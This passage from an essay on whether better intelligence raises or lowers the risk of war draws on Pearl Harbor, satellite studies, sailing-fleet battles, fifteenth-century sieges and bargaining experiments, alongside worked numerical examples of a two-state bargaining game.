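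Historians weigh the reasons for the change differently. China had protested against the truce, Churchill had passed on doubts about it, and Roosevelt had just heard that Japanese troopships were moving south. None of these was a report that Japan would back down. Some officials did underrate Japan's resolve. On 27 November Stanley Hornbeck, Hull's adviser on East Asia, offered odds of five to one that the United States and Japan would not be at war by 15 December. But the people who made the decision expected war. Roosevelt had warned on 25 November that Japan might attack within days, and Hull told Stimson, by then secretary of war, that the matter was now in the hands of the army and navy. The decision therefore fits poorly with the idea that a state demands more because it thinks its rival is irresolute.

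The standard view does not easily explain this case either, since the Americans knew Japan's terms and deadline and the talks still failed. This may be because the intelligence was worse than it looked. Defence lawyers at the Tokyo war crimes trial pointed out errors in the American translations. The translators wrote "revised ultimatum", for example, where Japan's foreign minister had described one set of terms as virtually final concessions. Keiichiro Komatsu, in *Origins of the Pacific War and the Importance of 'Magic'* (1999), argues that such mistakes helped destroy the talks by deepening American distrust.

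In the game between A and B, a report that exaggerates B's resolve makes A's demand more modest. The translations could instead have led the United States to demand more, because they made Japan look insincere as well as determined, and a truce has little value if the other side seems likely to break it. Powell saw the same commitment problem in Britain's view of Hitler in 1939. Other historians doubt that better translations would have helped, because the Americans would not accept Japanese troops staying in China and Japan's army refused to bring them home.

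The cables also left large gaps, and Washington knew a good deal about whether Japan would fight but much less about where. Japan's diplomats in Washington did not know about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor, so reading their cables could not reveal it. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) attributes the American surprise to the difficulty of picking out the few relevant signals from many irrelevant or misleading ones. Japan's carriers sailed for Hawaii before Hull's statement reached Tokyo, though with orders to turn back if the talks succeeded.

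### Satellites and surprise attack

Statistical studies cover many more disputes than archival research can, but in much less detail. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021) compares pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to see which had militarised disputes with high casualties. A militarised dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force, and most never become wars. A pair was significantly less likely to have a high-casualty dispute if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. Early and Gartzke report in an article for Good Authority that the finding holds when they allow for alliances, power and distance. A more limited test suggests that commercial satellite images, widely available since about 2000, also reduce the risk.

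Satellites might differ from spies, according to an article for the Lowy Institute. A government that finds a weakness through a spy is tempted to exploit it in an attack, because the enemy would repair the weakness if the government revealed what it knew. Satellites work even when everyone knows about them. An attacker knows that others will see it massing troops, and a state that can watch its neighbours has less reason to strike first out of fear. If satellites give one side a military advantage, both sides know it and can adjust their bargaining. The benefit seems to come partly from B knowing that A is watching, which makes no difference when B can only accept or refuse a single demand.

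Satellites are much better at showing strength than resolve. Early and Gartzke acknowledged this in their Good Authority article, written during the Russian build-up around Ukraine before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. They argued that satellites could establish the "what" but not the "why", though they thought that the loss of surprise might give Vladimir Putin pause. Everybody could count the troops, but governments still disagreed about whether Putin would use them, although one invasion does not overturn a pattern found over 60 years.

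The pattern is hard to interpret. For most of those years only a handful of states had satellites, mainly great powers with nuclear weapons and other reasons to avoid bloody wars with each other. Allowing for power and alliances removes some of the difference between these states and others, but probably not all of it. States also acquired satellites gradually, so the effect of satellites is hard to separate from other changes in world politics after 1950.

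### Uncertainty and optimism about strength

Most other statistical work tries to measure uncertainty or optimism about who would win. Scholars cannot see leaders' beliefs, so they use substitutes, such as parity in military power, which Reed used. Lindsey notes that Slantchev used the same substitute in 2004 and found that uncertainty goes with longer wars.

Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, checked whether parity is a good substitute for uncertainty by using text-analysis software on 188 American National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' formal assessments. Analysts seemed at least as uncertain about evenly matched adversaries as about unequal ones. This supports the substitute only a little, since there may be no difference between the two groups. The analysts also saw evenly matched adversaries as more threatening, so a study that uses parity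 to stand for uncertainty may be measuring threat instead.

Kaplow and Gartzke (2021), in *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, compare published estimates of countries' military power, treating a country's strength as more uncertain when its estimates are less reliable. They attribute this uncertainty both to the country itself and to its strategic surroundings. They do not say whether governments with better estimates fight less.

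A 2016 study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub uses secret alliances to find cases where states probably disagreed about their strength. A state with a secret ally counts on help that its opponent does not know about, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 1. Chicago Policy Review's *When the Unknown Creates False Optimism* (2017) reports that this mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7% to 4.3%. When Bas and Schub measured optimism by the sum of the two estimates, an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the likelihood from 2.6% to 3.1%.

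The other study concerns uncertainty about the outcome of a war that third parties might join. Bas and Schub argue that an aggressor is more cautious when many states of similar strength could intervene on either side. Their measure of this uncertainty covers all the relevant states and gives more weight to powerful ones. According to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire* (2017), moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the measure lowered the likelihood of conflict from 15.6% to 9.7%. The expected number of new conflicts each year fell from about 11 to less than one. Within regions, the expected number fell by about three quarters.

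The two results are compatible because uncertainty differs from optimism. A government that has no idea who would win may stay cautious, while another may be confident and wrong. The second study is still hard to reconcile with the standard view that the weaker side should concede without a fight when the other side's victory is predictable. It suggests that making the outcomes of wars more predictable would not necessarily make wars less common. But its measure depends on how power is spread among states, and a world with several great powers differs from a world with one or two in many ways besides predictability.

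The alliance study is also open to the objection that states signing secret alliances may already be planning a war. Lindsey raises the same problem about a 2004 study by Brian Lai, who found that crises more often end in war when states mobilise in secret. Neither study can show whether a government was reasonably optimistic, given what it knew, or was fooling itself.

The statistical study that comes closest to addressing resolve is *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict*, which covers disputes from 1920 to 2001. It argues that leaders become less sure about a rival when one of the rival's allies undergoes political change at home, such as a shift in the groups that support its leader. The two sides may then judge the rival's strength and resolve differently and become more likely to fight. The study treats resolve and strength together and uses political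 change as a proxy for what leaders no longer know. Such change can also alter how willing the ally is to help, not just how well others can judge that willingness.

In *Are You Certain*, Schub measured how certain American officials sounded about an opponent's military characteristics, using more than 850 texts from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises. Greater certainty is associated with peace when officials have good grounds for it, but it can make war more likely when they are surer than their evidence allows. Schub finds this overconfidence most common when leaders have no combat experience or exclude the officials who run diplomacy from the assessment.

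In the game between A and B, the effect of such overconfidence also depends on what A would have demanded without intelligence reports. Suppose A is 75% sure that B is resolute, and its intelligence service has a precision of 55%. If A knew that precision, it would ignore the reports, and there would be no war. If A believed the precision was 80%, it would make the tough demand after every report of "irresolute", and 34 crises in 100 would end in war. But if A started out only 40% sure that B was resolute, the same mistake would reduce the number of wars in 100 crises from 40 to 18, because A would make the safe demand after every report of "resolute".

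### Fleets that could sail away

Lindsey found a way to test the role of optimism without measuring anyone's beliefs. In the age of sail, a fleet that met an enemy could usually try to leave. It lost no territory by leaving, and governments seldom punished admirals for avoiding a fight they were likely to lose. Even the slower fleet might escape if the wind changed.

Suppose one fleet has 1,000 guns and the other 700. The admiral of the smaller fleet can see the difference, and will stay to fight only with reason to believe in some hidden advantage, such as better crews. The other admiral should realise this, and will fight only if still confident. When both choose to fight, the smaller fleet's hidden advantages should on average offset the larger fleet's extra guns, so the number of guns should not predict the winner. But if one side could not leave, the number of guns should predict the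 winner.

Lindsey collected data on 92 British naval battles fought between 1650 and 1833 in which each side had at least four ships. Both sides chose to fight in 34 of them. In 20, one fleet chased and caught the other. In the other 38, at least one fleet could not reasonably leave, usually because it was trapped or escorting a convoy. For most battles Lindsey measured strength by the number of guns, and the margin of victory by the share of the enemy's ships that each side captured or sank.

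| Type of battle | Extra share of the enemy's ships lost when a fleet's share of the guns is 10 points higher |
|---|---|
| One side fled or could not leave | about 15 points |
| Both sides chose to fight | about 1 point |

The side that chose to fight an opponent who was fleeing or could not leave also did well regardless of how many guns each side had, taking or sinking about five more ships on average than it lost. The Earl of Torrington's defeat at Beachy Head in 1690 shows what could happen when a commander was forced to fight. With 56 ships against 75, Torrington and the fleet's senior officers had agreed to retreat, but the queen ordered them to fight. The French won heavily, and a court martial acquitted Torrington.

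This is good evidence for one part of the standard view. Commanders who could easily avoid a costly fight seem to have fought when private information made both of them optimistic. The estimate for battles that both sides chose is rough because it rests on only 34 cases. Judging by the standard errors, the figure of about 1 point could plausibly be as high as 9. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of battle is statistically significant. Lindsey's admirals also had no demand to adjust. Better information could lead an admiral to leave or to stay and fight, but it could not lead to a better offer. Their information was also more about the strength of the fleets, including their own, than about the enemy's resolve.

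Governments may also learn from battles once a war is under way. Kristopher Ramsay's *Settling It on the Field* (2008) examines how battlefield events affect when wars end. The effect of information is harder to isolate here, because both governments learn something from a lost battle that also destroys part of an army. Fey's model of battles that change the odds includes both effects. A study of when wars end also leaves out the crises in which information prevented a war or led a government to demand too much, because it begins after bargaining has failed.

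### News of the cannon

Tchaouchev (2025), also titled *Learning When to Fight*, comes closest to observing a sudden improvement in what both sides knew. By the 1440s European gunsmiths could make cannon that broke through castle walls, but many commanders did not believe it. In 1453 the Ottomans used about 70 guns to break the walls of Constantinople, which people thought were the strongest in Europe. Refugees, eyewitnesses and some of the first printed texts then spread the news. Philip the Good, duke of Burgundy, responded by asking for hundreds more gunners.

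Sieges fit the bargaining model fairly well, because the two sides usually negotiated first and both preferred a surrender on terms to a long siege. If attackers and defenders agreed that the walls would fall, they should have found it easier to settle. News of the fall of Constantinople travelled slowly, and the first Greek refugees reached England two years after it. Tchaouchev therefore expected sieges to decline first in places closer to Constantinople, as measured by the cost of medieval transport.

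Tchaouchev assembled a record of 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, grouped them by Catholic diocese, and compared how the number of sieges changed after the fall of Constantinople in 1453 in dioceses near the city and far from it. In the five years after the fall, a diocese one standard deviation closer to the city had about 0.9 fewer sieges, a drop of 94% in the analysis with the most controls. Over ten years the drop was 80%. The effect was strongest in the early years, before the news had reached everywhere.

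These percentages depend on the extra controls. Without them, the estimates imply a drop of about half in both periods. The five-year analysis also draws on only 73 dioceses. Dioceses with above-average and below-average transport costs may have followed different trends even before 1453, although a year-by-year test found little sign of this.

Other events also reduced fighting near Constantinople. The Peace of Lodi ended a war among the main Italian states in 1454, and the Ottoman threat might have persuaded European rulers to stop fighting each other. Tchaouchev finds little evidence of such unity. The most demanding estimates compare dioceses within the same state, which should separate the effect of the news from that of a statewide peace. The main result also holds with other measures of distance.

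The news of 1453 that cannon worked was about strength, and it reached both attackers and defenders. It may have emboldened attackers to demand more, but it also made defenders readier to yield. A display of strength still did not always settle the matter. When besiegers set up their guns outside Bamburgh Castle in 1464, their commander threatened to behead a member of the garrison for every shot that damaged the walls, yet the guns still had to fire. If attackers alone had known what their cannon could do, they might have demanded more from defenders who still trusted their walls. A secret report about resolve leaves the two sides in a similar position, because A acts on information that B cannot correct.

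### Bargaining in the laboratory

In an experiment, unlike in archival or statistical research, the researcher decides what each person knows. In 1991 the economists Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money that could be large or small, and only one of them knew which. The other could hold out for more at the risk of losing some of the money for both, as workers do when they strike against an employer whose profits they can't see. The theory predicts strikes when the larger sum is likely enough to make holding out worthwhile, and strikes were more common under those conditions. The same kind of threshold determines whether A makes the tough demand.

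Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* separates the effects of private information from those of commitment problems. Players fought much more often when power was about to shift from one to the other and neither could promise not to exploit the change. Under those conditions, adding private information had no significant effect on how often they fought. This supports Powell's warning against blaming every war on private information, but it does not show that private information is harmless when power is stable.

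Neither experiment varied how accurately proposers could read their opponents' resolve, as a direct test would need to do. A researcher could build such a test from the numbers in the game between A and B, telling some proposers that 40% of their opponents were resolute and others that 75% were, then giving them reports of different precision about their opponents' resolve. At a precision of 80%, wars should fall from 40% to 8% in the first group and rise from zero to 15% in the second. Such a rise would support the argument that better intelligence can cause wars. If proposers in the second group kept making the safe demand after reassuring reports, that would count against it.

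Real people would not follow these predictions exactly. In ultimatum games, one person proposes how to split a sum, and the other can refuse and leave both with nothing. People often refuse a share of a fifth or less, so an irresolute B might likewise reject the 0.15 that the tough demand leaves it. Suppose a third of irresolute rivals do this and A knows it. The tough demand is then worth making only when A's belief that B is resolute is below 50%, instead of two thirds. If A started with a belief of 75%, it would still make the tough demand after a report of "irresolute" with a precision of 80%, and the refusals would raise the chance of war from 15% to about 22%. With a precision of 70%, A would no longer make the tough demand, and the chance of war would fall from 22.5% to zero. Resentment of harsh demands can therefore make intelligence more or less dangerous.

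Lindsey doubts that games played for small sums capture decisions that risk thousands of lives. Experiments in which participants are told the odds also don't show how governments form their beliefs. Small changes to the rules of a bargaining game can greatly change its predictions, so a result from one laboratory procedure may not carry over to another.

### What an average can hide

Better intelligence can raise or lower the risk of war depending on what a government already believes, so an average over many crises can be misleading. Suppose some governments are optimistic and think there is a 40% chance that their rival is resolute, while the rest are pessimistic and put the chance at 75%. Intelligence that is right 80% of the time cuts the optimists' risk of war from 40% to 8% but raises the pessimists' risk from zero to 15%. The average change depends on how many governments are in each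 group.

| Share of governments that are pessimistic | Wars per 100 crises without intelligence | Wars per 100 crises with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 9 |
| 50% | 20 | 11.5 |
| 68% | 13 | 13 |
| 90% | 4 | 14 |

In the second row, a statistician would find that intelligence reduces war, although it makes war more likely in half of the crises. In the third row, the statistician would find no effect, although intelligence matters in every crisis. Researchers could avoid this problem if they knew what each government would have demanded without intelligence, but none of the statistical studies includes that information. A finding from one period may also not hold in another when governments are more cautious.

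Governments also choose how much intelligence to gather, and this can reverse the correlation between intelligence and war. Intelligence with a precision of 80% is worth 0.0375 to the pessimistic A but only 0.012 to the optimistic one, so if it costs 0.02, only the pessimists buy it. Governments with intelligence then go to war in 15% of their crises and governments without it in 40%. Intelligence therefore appears to keep the peace, even though every government that bought it would have avoided war without it.

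The bias can also run the other way, because a government usually spies hardest on the rivals it expects to fight. This would make intelligence look dangerous even if it prevented some of those wars. If Lindsey is right that an attacker stops gathering intelligence once it gets good news, as with Iraq in 2003, the governments that knew least would also include some that were trying to look ready to fight. In Gibilisco and colleagues' model of secret learning, the cost of information changes both how often a state learns and what its rival demands, so a correlation between learning and war reflects both effects.

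A researcher would therefore do better to look for changes in intelligence that had nothing to do with the dispute. Stimson, for example, closed the Cipher Bureau because he believed a government should not read other countries' mail, not because of anything Japan had done. A codebreaker's sudden success or a rival's routine change of cipher might also work. For each change, the researcher would need records of what the government was demanding before and after. From a single case such as London in 1930, the researcher can't separate the effect of the missing cables from the effects of everything else that had changed since 1921.
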